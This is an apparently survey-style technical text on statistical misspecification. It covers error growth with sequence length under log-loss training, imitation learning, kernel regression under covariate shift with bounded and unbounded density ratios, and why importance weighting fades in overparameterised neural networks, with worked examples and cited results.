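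If the class of models contains the true distribution, training with log loss gives $D^2\le2\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)/n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With a million candidate models and 10,000 training sequences, $D^2$ is at most 0.0034 with probability at least 95%. This bound does not grow with sequence length, even though the model is fed its own output during generation.

Under misspecification, it can. Suppose that every prompt has one correct answer, which is $H$ tokens long, and training can choose between two models:

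- Model A is perfect on 999 prompts out of 1,000. On the remaining one, it gives each correct token a probability of $1/2$.
- Model B gives the first correct token a probability of 0.51 on every prompt and, after a correct first token, makes no mistakes.

For answers of 1,000 tokens, model A has an average log loss of $0.001\times1000\times\log2=0.693$. Model B's is lower, at $-\log0.51=0.673$, so training selects model B even with unlimited data. But model B gets 49% of answers wrong, compared with about 0.1% for model A.

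The damage depends on the length of the answers. With 100 tokens, the log loss of model A is only 0.069, so a model like B would have to get fewer than 6.7% of answers wrong to beat it. With ten tokens, it would have to get fewer than 0.7% wrong. Log loss penalizes every token of a bad answer, but a user who wants a correct answer loses just one answer, whatever its length.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that minimizing log loss can select a model whose squared Hellinger distance from the true distribution exceeds the smallest in the class by a factor proportional to $H$. They also prove that this factor is at most of order $H\log W/\delta$ if the true probability of a token is never more than $W$ times the model's, where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure.

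Two changes to training improve this bound. The first is to train several models on separate parts of the data and choose among them with a robust comparison, which removes the $1/\delta$. The second applies when the true distribution is a larger model whose probabilities are available, as when developers train a small model to imitate a large one. Mixing in a little of the large model's probability during training then replaces $\log W$ with a logarithm of $H$ and the sample size. Neither change removes the factor of $H$.

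### Trade-offs between accuracy and computation

The $\rho$-estimator does remove it. Like disagreement-based regression, it compares every model with its rivals, but it compares whole sequences and limits how much any one sequence can count. In the example, each sequence counts for at most 1, so model A's failure on one prompt in a thousand adds at most 0.001 to the average, and the method chooses model A. In general, the chosen model's squared Hellinger distance is at most a constant times the best in the class, plus a sampling term, for any length $H$. The method again requires solving a min-max problem over the whole class, which makes it impractical for large models.

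Changing the loss for individual tokens is not enough. Rohatgi and colleagues consider any method that picks the predictor for each position in turn, using only the predictors it has already picked and exact knowledge of the true distribution up to that position. They construct a class for which every such method has an error of order $H$ times the best possible.

This barrier may matter less in practice than the theorem suggests. The class in the proof has separate parameters for each position, whereas ordinary language models share parameters across positions. The best error in the construction is also only $2^{-H}$, or about $10^{-30}$ for 100 tokens, so an error 100 times as large would still be too small to notice. The theorem rules out a general constant-factor guarantee, but it does not show that a noticeable loss is unavoidable.

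A second limit concerns computing time and applies to models that calculate each token's probability from a weighted sum of fixed features. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a constant factor for all such models, or even certain factors that grow very slowly with $H$. No one has ruled out a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves a factor of $\sqrt H$.

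When the vocabulary has only two tokens, more computation improves accuracy somewhat. An algorithm that learns blocks of $K$ tokens at a time reduces the factor from order $H$ to order $H/K$. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed $K$, but its running time grows at least exponentially with $K$.

### Does the growth with length depend on the measure?

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the factor of $H$ comes from measuring error by Hellinger distance. They instead use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between whole sequences, which is the objective of log-loss training. It equals the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over prefixes from the true distribution. Under this measure, the error from log-loss training is within a constant factor of that of the best model in the class, and the factor does not grow with $H$.

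The length $H$ still appears in the sampling error, which is of order $H/n$ apart from terms that depend on the class. Xu and colleagues prove that this dependence is unavoidable, even for models that share parameters across positions. They regard the sampling error as the better place for $H$, because more data can offset it there.

Their result is correct, but changing the measure removes the factor of $H$ without improving the chosen model. In the example with 1,000-token answers, training selects model B because it has the lowest KL divergence, yet B gets 49% of answers wrong while model A gets almost none wrong. The KL guarantee also allows the best divergence in the class to grow with length, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge it typically does.

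Rohatgi and colleagues had given another reason against using KL divergence. It is infinite if a model gives zero probability to a sequence that can occur, however rare the sequence is. The newer guarantee avoids this by assuming that no model in the class gives any token much less than its true probability. KL divergence suits someone who needs accurate probabilities for existing text, while Hellinger distance is closer to what matters for the quality of generated text.

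### Imitating an expert

Next-token prediction is a special case of imitation learning, in which a policy learns from an expert's demonstrations. The demonstrations show the states that the expert visits, but the policy will encounter the states that its own actions lead to. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that in tasks with continuous actions, such as controlling a robot, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, compared with at most polynomially for discrete tokens such as those in text. This can happen even when the expert and the imitator are both simple, smooth policies. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states can prevent the exponential growth.

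In robotics, misspecification often has a physical cause. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, mention human drivers who understand hand gestures that a self-driving car cannot recognise, and humanoid robots whose bodies cannot reproduce a person's movements. Such a learner cannot avoid all mistakes. It also cannot tell from demonstrations alone which mistakes are harmless and which lead to worse ones later, so it generally needs to interact with its environment.

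If the learner already knows how the environment responds to actions, it can calculate which states and actions each policy would produce. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give a method that uses this to find a policy whose states and actions resemble the expert's. Apart from sampling error, its shortfall in total reward is at most

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{\pi}\|d^\pi-d^E\|_1,$$

where $d^\pi$ and $d^E$ are the distributions of states and actions under policy $\pi$ and under the expert, and the minimum is over the class. The method evaluates each policy on the inputs that the policy itself would create, which ordinary imitation does not do. But it has to compare all the policies in the class, so it is mainly of theoretical interest.

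A more efficient approach lets the learner practise from states in the expert's demonstrations, so it doesn't have to discover them by trial and error. This works well if the learner can match the expert. Otherwise, it may practise in situations it will never reach. For example, a robot might learn to complete a backflip from the halfway point without being able to get there.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore recommend adding starting states that a good policy within the class would visit, perhaps from recordings of less skilled robots. They prove that the benefit depends on how well the added states cover the states that the best achievable policy visits. In their experiments on control and locomotion tasks, broader starting states also worked better under misspecification. The remedy resembles importance weighting, except that the inputs that matter depend on the best policy, which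 the learner does not know in advance.

The environment may also change after training. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) considers an imitator deployed under new dynamics, where the same actions lead to different states. For each policy in a misspecified class, it takes the probability that the policy departs from the expert at some point in a trajectory, under the old dynamics and under the new ones. The larger of these two probabilities is the policy's misspecification, and the benchmark is the lowest misspecification in the class. This benchmark resembles $\lambda$, except that it uses the larger of the two errors instead of their sum.

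## Kernel regression: a class that can approximate any function

In kernel regression, the function space can exclude the regression function $f^*$ and still contain functions arbitrarily close to it, whereas a class of straight lines that excludes $f^*$ stays some distance away from it. Misspecification in kernel regression therefore need not cause a permanent error, but it can slow learning, and a penalty on complexity largely determines how much the input distribution matters.

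### The function space and its penalty

A kernel $K(x,x')$ measures the similarity of two inputs. The Gaussian kernel $e^{-(x-x')^2}$, for example, is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Kernel ridge regression predicts with a weighted sum of such bumps, one centred on each training input. A sum with as many coefficients as examples can usually pass through every outcome, noise included, so the method adds a penalty and minimises

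$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)^2+\lambda\|f\|^2.$$

The norm $\|f\|$ is large for functions that vary sharply. A large penalty factor $\lambda$ therefore gives a smooth fit, and a small one lets the fit follow the data closely. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the joint error in domain adaptation.)

To define the norm, write $f$ as a sum $\sum_j\theta_j\phi_j$ of fixed building blocks, which typically become more and more wiggly. Then

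$$\|f\|^2=\sum_j\frac{\theta_j^2}{\mu_j},$$

where the numbers $\mu_j$ shrink towards zero, so that wiggly components cost more. The function space, known as a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, consists of the functions with a finite norm. If $\mu_j$ falls as $j^{-1/s}$, the number $s$, between 0 and 1, measures how rich the space is. Lines and polynomials of fixed degree have only finitely many building blocks.

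### A jump in mean income

Suppose mean income is flat except for a jump of 1 at graduation, three quarters of the way up the schooling scale. Let the penalty be $\lambda$ times the total squared slope, $\lambda\int f'(x)^2dx$, which corresponds to $s=1/2$. The jump is outside the space because its penalty would be infinite, but a steep ramp is inside. With evenly spread inputs, a ramp of width $h$ has a misfit of $h/12$ and a total squared slope of $1/h$. Narrowing the ramp brings it arbitrarily close to $f^*$, but its norm grows without limit.

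So the class has no best member, since a narrower ramp always does better. The limit that the ramps approach is $f^*$ under any input distribution that covers the range. At a fixed penalty, however, the distribution still matters. With unlimited data, the fit minimises

$$\int p(x)\big(f(x)-f^*(x)\big)^2dx+\lambda\int f'(x)^2dx,$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $\lambda f''=p\,(f-f^*)$. If the density $p$ is constant near the jump, the error at distance $d$ from it is

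$$\tfrac12e^{-d\sqrt{p/\lambda}}.$$

The fit is sharper where inputs are common. Let the density near graduation be 0.2 in the source and 1.8 in the target, as in the right half of the threshold example, and let $\lambda=0.0002$. A fit to the source distribution then has an average squared error of 0.0142 on the target, compared with 0.0047 for a fit to the target distribution. More data will not remove this difference if $\lambda$ stays the same. Dividing $\lambda$ by 100 divides both errors by 10, and they tend to zero as $\lambda$ does.

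An analyst can also match the target fit near the jump by dividing the source penalty by 9, the density ratio there. Importance weighting does this automatically. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, point out that weighting gives each example its own penalty, $n\lambda/w(x_i)$, so the fit follows heavily weighted examples more closely. As $\lambda$ tends to zero, these penalties vanish and the fit passes through every training point regardless of the weights. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *High-Dimensional Kernel Methods under Covariate Shift*, study the case where the number of input dimensions grows in proportion to the number of examples. They find that weighting can reduce the variance of the fit. Close to interpolation, their bound on the bias includes a term that depends only on the shift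 and does not vanish, but with a well-chosen penalty the bias tends to zero.

### Bounded density ratios

With finite data, the penalty has to be large enough to suppress noise. Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, analyse this choice when $f^*$ is in the space and the density ratio never exceeds $B$. With high probability, unweighted kernel ridge regression has a target error of at most

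$$4\lambda B\|f^*\|^2+80\sigma^2B\,\frac{\log n}{n}\sum_j\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\lambda B},$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise. The first term is the bias from the penalty, and the second is the effect of noise. A larger $B$ increases the bias, so the best $\lambda$ is smaller. With $s=1/2$, it is proportional to $B^{-1/3}$, so an eightfold increase in $B$ halves the penalty.

The resulting error is of order $(\sigma^2B\log n/n)^{1/(1+s)}$, which gives an exponent of $2/3$ when $s=1/2$. Ma and colleagues also prove that for every $B$ there is a source and target pair on which no method can guarantee a better rate, apart from the logarithmic factor. The analyst needs to know only $B$, not the ratio at individual inputs. *Spectral Algorithms under Covariate Shift* (2025) similarly proves optimal rates without weights for a wider family of methods, when the ratio is bounded and $f^*$ is in the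 space.

These results resemble the optimality of maximum likelihood for correct parametric models, but here a correct class is not enough to make ERM optimal under covariate shift. Ma and colleagues consider ERM restricted to functions with $\|f\|\le1$, when $\|f^*\|$ is exactly 1, so the class is the smallest ball around zero that contains $f^*$. This method is optimal without a shift, but they construct shifted problems with $s=1/2$ where its error is at least of order $B^3/n^2$.

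With a million examples and $B=10{,}000$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the penalised method has an error of about 0.05, while the lower bound for restricted ERM is about 1. Roughly speaking, restricted ERM uses its limited norm where source inputs are common, partly to fit noise, and may have too little left to fit inputs that are rare in the source but common in the target. The penalised method with a suitably small $\lambda$ can exceed the norm of $f^*$. In simulations with 8,000 to 128,000 examples, Ma and colleagues found that the squared norm of the penalised fits increased steadily with $B$.

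The theorem concerns severe shifts, because the lower bound exceeds the penalised method's rate only when $B$ is above about $n^{4/7}$, or 2,700 for a million examples. For a fixed $B$, the lower bound falls faster than that rate, so the theorem does not show that restricted ERM remains worse than the penalised method as $n$ grows. But it does show that plain ERM is not always optimal when the class contains $f^*$.

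### Unbounded ratios and truncated weights

Even a slight shift can have an unbounded density ratio. Ma and colleagues give the example of a normal target with variance 1 and a normal source with variance 0.9, both centred on zero. The ratio grows without limit in the tails, but its mean square under the source is only 1.006, so weighting would barely reduce the effective sample size. They therefore replace the bound $B$ with the weaker requirement that $E_S[w(x)^2]$ be at most $V^2$.

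The argument for unweighted regression then becomes weaker. Let $g=\hat f-f^*$ be the error of the fit. With a bounded ratio, $E_T[g^2]\le B\,E_S[g^2]$. With only a finite second moment, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$E_T[g^2]=E_S[w\,g^2]\le V\sqrt{E_S[g^4]}\le VM\sqrt{E_S[g^2]}$$

if $|g|$ never exceeds $M$. The guarantee now involves the square root of the source error, which shrinks more slowly. Feng, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift*, extend the analysis to other losses and obtain slower rates for unweighted fits in this case. For a kernel with $D$ building blocks, their bound is of order $(V^4D\log n/n)^{1/3}$.

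They call the unweighted method suboptimal based on an upper bound on its error, which may be too pessimistic. In the earlier Gaussian regression with a mean shift, the ratio was also unbounded with a finite second moment, yet the error of unweighted least squares still fell as $1/n$. The analysis shows only that the bounded-ratio argument no longer gives an optimal guarantee for unweighted regression.

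Truncated weights do have such a guarantee. Ma and colleagues replace each ratio by

$$\min\{w(x),\sqrt{n}\,V\}.$$

Since the ratio averages at most $V^2$ over the target, Markov's inequality implies that capping changes the weights of at most a share $V/\sqrt n$ of target inputs. With $V=2$ and 10,000 examples, the cap is 200 and the share is at most 2%. The cap limits the variance that any one example can add, and the bias from capping disappears as $n$ grows. For $s=1/2$, the error is of order $(\sigma^2V^2\log^3n/n)^{2/3}$, which is optimal apart from logarithms. The proof requires $f^*$ to be in the space and the building blocks $\phi_j$ to share a common bound, but some kernels have no such bound.

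Feng and colleagues compared weighted and unweighted fits in simulations, predicting a quantile of outcomes around a sine curve. The two fits had similar errors when the ratio was bounded. When it was unbounded, the weighted fit was better at every penalty they tried. But the shift was also much larger in the unbounded setting, so the experiment can't separate the effect of an unbounded ratio from that of a larger shift. The ratio never exceeds about 4 in the bounded setting, while its second moment is about 30,000 in the unbounded one. About 8% of target inputs in the unbounded setting lie above 2, where a sample of 500 source inputs will usually contain none.

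They also classified 900 raisins from measurements of their shape, creating the shift by sampling according to one of the measurements. Truncated weights always did better than no weights, and with a suitable cap they were slightly more accurate and less variable than uncapped weights.

### When the space cannot approximate $f^*$

Gogolashvili and colleagues consider the case where $f^*$ is outside the space but has a closest approximation within it, called its projection. They prove that a weighted fit converges to the projection under whichever input distribution the weighted data represent, as it does with straight lines.

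This result does not apply to the jump in income, because the jump has no closest approximation in the space. If a space can approximate every function, as the Gaussian kernel's can, it contains a closest approximation (a projection) of $f^*$ only when $f^*$ is itself in the space. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) accordingly describes the setting as a "(simplified) misspecified case". The setting includes polynomial kernels, kernels built from a fixed number of random features, and additive kernels. Additive kernels give predictors of the form $g(x_1)+h(x_2)$, which can fit any curve in each input but no interaction between the inputs.

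An additive class shows that infinite flexibility in one respect does not remove the dependence on the inputs. Suppose mean income is $x_1x_2$, the product of schooling and experience, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If the two are independent with means $m_1$ and $m_2$, the best additive predictor is

$$m_2x_1+m_1x_2-m_1m_2,$$

and its error is $(x_1-m_1)(x_2-m_2)$. Let both inputs be evenly spread in the source and have density $2x$ in the target. The source predictor has a misfit of $1/144$ on the target, compared with $1/324$ for the target's own best predictor. The difference, about 0.0039, is permanent, and more than half of the source predictor's misfit.

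The rate at which the weighted fit approaches the target projection depends on $s$, on the smoothness $r$ of the projection and on the density ratio. Gogolashvili and colleagues let $r$ run from $1/2$, for the roughest functions in the space, to 1. They require all moments of the ratio to be finite and not to grow too quickly, with a number $q$ between 0 for a bounded ratio and 1 for the heaviest tails allowed. The average squared distance from the projection is then of order

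$$n^{-2r/(2r+s(1-q)+q)}.$$

With $r=s=1/2$, this rate is $n^{-2/3}$ for a bounded ratio and $n^{-1/2}$ for $q=1$. Truncating the weights at a level that grows suitably with $n$ brings the rate arbitrarily close to $n^{-2/3}$ again. But the moment condition doesn't measure the severity of a shift well. Even the slight Gaussian shift above violates it, because the average of $w^9$ over the target is infinite.

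In their simulations, the regression function was

$$f^*(x)=e^{-1/x^{2k}},$$

which is a smooth dip for $k=1$ and nearly a step down and up again for $k=25$. The source inputs had mean 0 and variance 0.5, and the target inputs mean 1.5 and variance 0.3. With a Gaussian kernel and the best penalty for each method, unweighted regression was slightly better for $k=1$, while weighting helped for $k=25$.

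Gogolashvili and colleagues interpret the second function as more misspecified. But both functions are outside the space, because a Gaussian kernel's space contains only functions that equal their Taylor series, and neither of these does at $x=0$. They differ in how easily the space can approximate them. Different projections cannot explain why weighting helps for $k=25$, since the kernel can approximate any function. The benefit is more like that in the income jump, where weights let the fit follow $f^*$ more closely where target inputs are common. With polynomial kernels, where the projections do differ, weighting clearly helped a straight-line fit.

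### Misspecification as a lack of smoothness

For a space that can approximate every function, the useful question is how far $f^*$ is from having a finite norm. Liu and Guo (2025), in *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression*, measure this by the largest $r$ for which

$$\sum_j\frac{\theta_j^2}{\mu_j^{2r}}$$

is finite, where $\theta_j$ are now the coefficients of $f^*$. At $r=1/2$ the sum is the squared norm, so smaller values mean that $f^*$ is outside the space. For the jump in income with evenly spread target inputs, $\theta_j$ falls as $1/j$ and $\mu_j$ as $1/j^2$, which allows any $r$ below $1/4$.

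Liu and Guo assume that the analyst knows the density ratio and that $f^*$ is bounded. They study fully weighted kernel ridge regression together with related methods such as gradient descent stopped early, where a shorter run has the effect of a larger penalty. Their errors are distances from $f^*$ itself, whereas Gogolashvili and colleagues measured distances from a projection. With a bounded ratio, the average squared error is of order

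$$n^{-2r/(2r+s)}\quad\text{if }2r>\alpha_0,\qquad n^{-2r/(\alpha_0+s)}\quad\text{if }2r\le\alpha_0,$$

apart from an arbitrarily small loss in the second exponent. The number $\alpha_0$, which is at least $s$, describes how smooth a function must be before the kernel's theory guarantees that it is bounded. The first rate is the best possible even without a shift.

For the penalty on squared slope, $\alpha_0=s=1/2$. The error bound for the jump therefore falls at nearly $n^{-1/2}$, compared with $n^{-2/3}$ for a function just inside the space. The error still goes to zero. If the ratio is bounded, it does so even without weights, because an unweighted fit with a suitably shrinking penalty approaches $f^*$ on the source.

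When the ratio is unbounded but satisfies the moment condition of Gogolashvili and colleagues, full weighting keeps almost the same rates for kernels with $\alpha_0=s$. For less favourable kernels, truncating the weights helps if $f^*$ is smooth enough ($2r>1$), and the rate is then arbitrarily close to optimal. For rougher functions, the guarantee for truncated weights is only about $n^{-2r/(1+s)}$. For the jump this is $n^{-1/3}$, which is worse than the guarantee for full weights. Liu and Guo leave open whether a better analysis would remove this disadvantage.

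### Estimating an unbounded ratio

An analyst who has to estimate an unbounded ratio faces a further difficulty, because the functions in these kernel spaces are bounded. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, get around this by comparing the target with a mixture of source and target. With equal shares in the mixture, the relative ratio is

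$$\frac{2w(x)}{1+w(x)},$$

which never exceeds 2. A ratio of 9 becomes 1.8, and a ratio of 99 becomes 1.98. They estimate this bounded function from unlabelled inputs, truncate the estimate and convert it back into an ordinary density ratio. The conversion magnifies small errors when the relative ratio is close to 2, which is why the truncation is necessary.

The regression then uses the estimated ratio as its weights. If all moments of the true ratio are finite, the average squared error comes arbitrarily close to $n^{-2r/(2r+1)}$, given about $n^{1+1/(2\iota)}$ unlabelled inputs from each of the source and target distributions, where $\iota$ measures the smoothness of the relative ratio. Ignoring constants, 1,000 labelled examples require about a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution at the lowest smoothness allowed, $\iota=1/2$, and about 32,000 from each at $\iota=1$.

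The theorem requires $f^*$ to be in the space, with $r$ at least $1/2$, so it does not cover the jump in income. Liu and colleagues say it is an open problem to handle an $f^*$ outside the space when the ratio is both unbounded and estimated. Their results, like Liu and Guo's, are purely theoretical.

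## Neural networks trained with importance weights

Importance weights move a misspecified straight line because the line has to make errors somewhere, and the weights determine where. Large neural networks can fit almost any training set. When a network makes no errors on its training examples, there are no errors for the weights to redistribute, so weighting often changes its predictions very little. But the network may still be wrong between the training examples, and developers often stop training well short of a perfect fit.

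### The fading effect of weights

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each from CIFAR-10. They reduced the weight of one class or the other to produce ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, these weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs. The effect faded over 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), and for most ratios the final networks were indistinguishable from networks trained without importance weights.

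On an average test image, 82% of the 17 models trained with different importance weights agreed on the label. Networks trained with the same importance weights but different random starting points agreed 78% of the time. The first figure is based on majority votes of nine networks, which removes some of the randomness, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Still, the importance weights appear to have had little effect by the end of training.

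The same thing happened with BERT, a pretrained language model, when Byrd and Lipton trained it further to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers typically stop this kind of training after three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights, the share of pairs BERT classified as matching took over 100 epochs to settle. An ordinary training run would therefore end while the weights still had an effect.

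These experiments weighted classes, as one would to correct for label shift. Class weights can change the best possible prediction at an input, whereas a density ratio can't, because it is the same for every label at that input. Class weights barely change the best prediction for clear photographs, though, and Byrd and Lipton acknowledge that an expressive enough model might be expected to ignore the weights.

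They therefore repeated the experiment with 5% of the training labels flipped, so that one cat photograph in 20 had the label "dog". With a weight of 256 on dogs, the best predictor for the weighted loss would classify every image as a dog, since $256\times0.05$ is greater than $0.95$. But the networks could still fit every training label, including the flipped ones, and the weights again had little effect.

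Stopping training early preserved the effect of the weights, and L2 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the squared parameters, restored some of it. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not restore any. In a deeper network, some effect remained after 1,000 epochs with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, but none remained without it. Byrd and Lipton could only speculate about the reason.

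### Why the weights stop mattering

An example with two training points shows the mechanism. Put an example with label 0 at $x=0$ and one with label 1 at $x=1$, and let the model predict 1 when its score, $bx-a$, is positive. The margin of an example is how far its score lies on the correct side of zero, which is $a$ for the first example and $b-a$ for the second. When a margin $m$ is large, the log loss is close to $e^{-m}$. If the second example has weight $w$, the total loss is therefore about

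$$e^{-a}+w\,e^{-(b-a)}.$$

For a given steepness $b$, setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero puts the boundary between the two predictions at

$$x=\frac ab=\frac12-\frac{\log w}{2b}.$$

With $w=256$, the boundary is at 0.22 when $b=10$ and at 0.47 when $b=100$. Once both examples are on the correct side, a steeper score always lowers the loss, so training keeps increasing the slope $b$, and the boundary approaches the midpoint whatever the weight. L2 regularisation stops $b$ from growing indefinitely, and early stopping interrupts its growth. Dropout does neither, which is Byrd and Lipton's explanation for why it behaves differently.

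The midpoint is the maximum-margin boundary, the one as far as possible from its nearest training example. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains why weights cannot change this boundary. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, which doesn't change where the examples are, so the boundary stays the same.

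*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that weights have no effect in the limit of infinite training for linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on separable data, meaning data that some linear classifier labels perfectly. The result covers any positive weights within fixed limits, so it applies to density ratios as well as class weights. However, the paper's bound on the distance from the maximum-margin solution shrinks only as $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million only halves the bound, so weights can matter for a long time in practice.

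For neural networks, the size of the margin provably tends to the same maximum whatever the weights, provided that any regularisation is very weak. This is weaker than proving that the weights don't affect the final predictor, because two networks with the same margin can still make different predictions away from the training examples.

When a linear classifier cannot separate the data, as is usual with a misspecified model class, the importance weights still affect the trained classifier. Xu and colleagues divide the data into a linearly separable part and a remainder. On the remainder, errors are unavoidable, and the loss has its minimum at a finite point that depends on the weights.

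### Regression and wide networks

Weights can also lose their effect under squared error, which has no exponential tail. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, consider a linear model with more parameters than training examples. Each step of gradient descent adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. The weights change the coefficients of that combination, but if the inputs are linearly independent, only one reachable set of parameters fits every training outcome. Any weighting that brings the training error to zero therefore leads to the same solution as ERM.

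They confirmed this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and a linear model with 784 parameters. Ordinary training, importance weighting and a method that keeps raising the weight of the worst-predicted group all reached the same parameters. A weak L2 penalty made no difference. With a penalty 100 times as strong, the three solutions differed, but the model no longer fitted the images exactly.

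Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide networks, even when the importance weights change during training, as long as they converge to positive values. They also show that if a regularised network reaches a training error below $\varepsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most $O(\sqrt\varepsilon)$. Regularisation therefore restores little of the importance weights' effect unless it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the training fit.

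Zhai and colleagues conclude that reweighting does not improve on ERM for such models. Their proof assumes that training continues long enough and that the networks are so wide that they behave almost like linear models with fixed features. They acknowledge that ordinary networks may behave differently and that early stopping helps on some easy tasks. They also note that the solution depends on the training inputs and the starting point. More data or better pretraining can therefore change the solution even when reweighting cannot.

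### Losses for which weights keep their effect

Wang and colleagues argue that in classification the exponential tail of the log loss is to blame, and they replace it with one that falls more slowly. In the two-point example, suppose the loss at a large margin $m$ is $1/m$ instead of $e^{-m}$. Minimising $1/a+w/(b-a)$ for a given $b$ puts the boundary at

$$x=\frac1{1+\sqrt w},$$

which is 0.06 for $w=256$, however steep the score becomes. The network can fit both examples perfectly and still leave more room around the one with the larger weight.

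This explanation doesn't cover Zhai and colleagues' regression result, where the loss has no such tail. In both cases, though, training can fit every example, so minimizing the weighted objective no longer requires accepting larger errors on some examples to reduce errors on others. Which of the many perfect fits the network reaches then depends on the loss and the training method.

Wang and colleagues tested their loss on two image tasks. In the first, the training data had ten times as many cats as dogs, and the test data had equal numbers. In the second, a network classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities. The training photographs fell into four groups by hair colour and sex, and the smallest group had only 33 of about 3,250 photographs. The test set had equal numbers from each group. The table shows average test accuracy over ten runs. "Stronger weights" are the usual weights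 raised to the power 1.5 for the animals and 2 for the faces.

| Training | Cats and dogs | Hair colour |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss, no weights | 60.5% | 79.6% |
| Log loss, usual weights | 57.8% | 79.3% |
| Log loss, stronger weights | 57.4% | 78.7% |
| Slower tail, no weights | 56.4% | 78.5% |
| Slower tail, usual weights | 60.4% | 80.7% |
| Slower tail, stronger weights | 63.0% | 82.7% |
| Log loss, usual weights, stopped early | 62.5% | 84.9% |
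| Slower tail, stronger weights, stopped early | 63.5% | 85.9% |

When training continued to a perfect fit, weighting helped with the new loss but not with the log loss. On the animal data, stopping early helped about as much as changing the loss, and on the face data it helped more. The new loss is therefore mainly useful when a developer wants the network to fit every training example.

Wang and colleagues give a theoretical basis for the stronger weights. In a simplified problem with two clusters of inputs, they prove an upper bound on the test error when the weight on the rarer class is about the cube of the imbalance. With ten times as many cats as dogs, the weight on dogs would be about 1,000 instead of 10. This choice of weight also gave the lowest error of those they compared in a simulation. With such weights, the training loss is no longer an unbiased estimate of the target loss,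 but the rarer class gets a larger margin. The weights depend on the label, so the result applies less directly to covariate shift.

### What weighting can do for a trained network

A network's architecture can be flexible enough to represent $f^*$ even if training never gets near it. In practice, the relevant model class is the set of predictors that training can reach, given the network's size, features, regularisation and number of steps. The threshold example shows how the role of weighting changes. The label is 1 only for inputs between 1/3 and 2/3, with 90% of source inputs in the left half of the range and 90% of target inputs in the right half.

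A network that can represent both edges of the interval, and is trained on many source examples near each, will learn the correct rule under either distribution. Weighting is then unnecessary, as it is for any well-specified class.

With too little data, a network can fit every training example and still mislabel many target inputs. Suppose only two training examples fall in the right half, one at 0.6 with label 1 and one at 0.9 with label 0. A network can fit both by switching from 1 to 0 anywhere between them. If it switches at the midpoint, 0.75, it mislabels the inputs between 2/3 and 0.75. These inputs make up 1.7% of the source distribution but 15% of the target distribution.

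Importance weighting cannot correct this mistake. Both examples have a density ratio of 9, and neither gives any information about where between 0.6 and 0.9 the label changes. If the weights were unequal, a loss that responds to them could move the boundary, but the weights don't show which direction is correct. Correcting the mistake requires more labels in this region or a justified assumption about the shape of the relation. The problem is underspecification, since the class contains the right answer but the data don't identify it.

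If the network's features allow only a single threshold, it behaves like the misspecified class in the earlier example. Unweighted training finds the rule with a target error of 60%, and weighted training finds the rule with a target error of 33%. A strong regularization penalty, a small network or a short training run can have a similar effect, because the network can't eliminate all its training errors and the importance weights influence which ones remain.

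This kind of misspecification can depend as much on the developer's choices as on the architecture. Training longer, weakening the penalty or adjusting the features may remove the need for weights, but can also increase overfitting. Xu and colleagues warn that regularisation strong enough to restore the effect of weights also alters the margin, so it won't necessarily improve predictions on the target distribution.

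Weighting also requires a usable density ratio. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* that this ratio is hard to estimate for complex, high-dimensional inputs. Weighting is therefore impractical for some networks that would benefit from it if the ratio were known.

### Linear heads on frozen features

A common way to adapt a large pretrained network is to freeze most of it and train only the last layer, or head, on its features. The head is a linear model, so it can be misspecified even if the whole network would not be. But if there are more features than examples, the head can often fit the training data perfectly, and the importance weights may again lose their effect.

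Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, study how strongly to weight such a head when groups of people or images become more or less common. They first derive the answer for a linear regression in which two groups have the same slopes but different averages. Let group 1 make up a share $p_S$ of the source and $p_T$ of the target, and let $g$ be the gap between the groups' averages. With $d$ features and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the best share to give group 1 in the weighted training data is

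$$p^*=\frac{p_T+\eta\,p_S}{1+\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n\,g^2\,p_S(1-p_S)}.$$

The usual importance weights give a group its target share, $p_T$, of the total weight, which is best only with unlimited data. In the earlier union example, where members earn 1 more than other workers, members are 20% of the training data and 60% of the target population. If the noise variance is 1, the best share of the weight for members is 52% for an analyst with 50 records and one feature. A network head with 2,000 features needs about 50,000 examples before 52% is best. With 10,000 examples, the best share is 38%.

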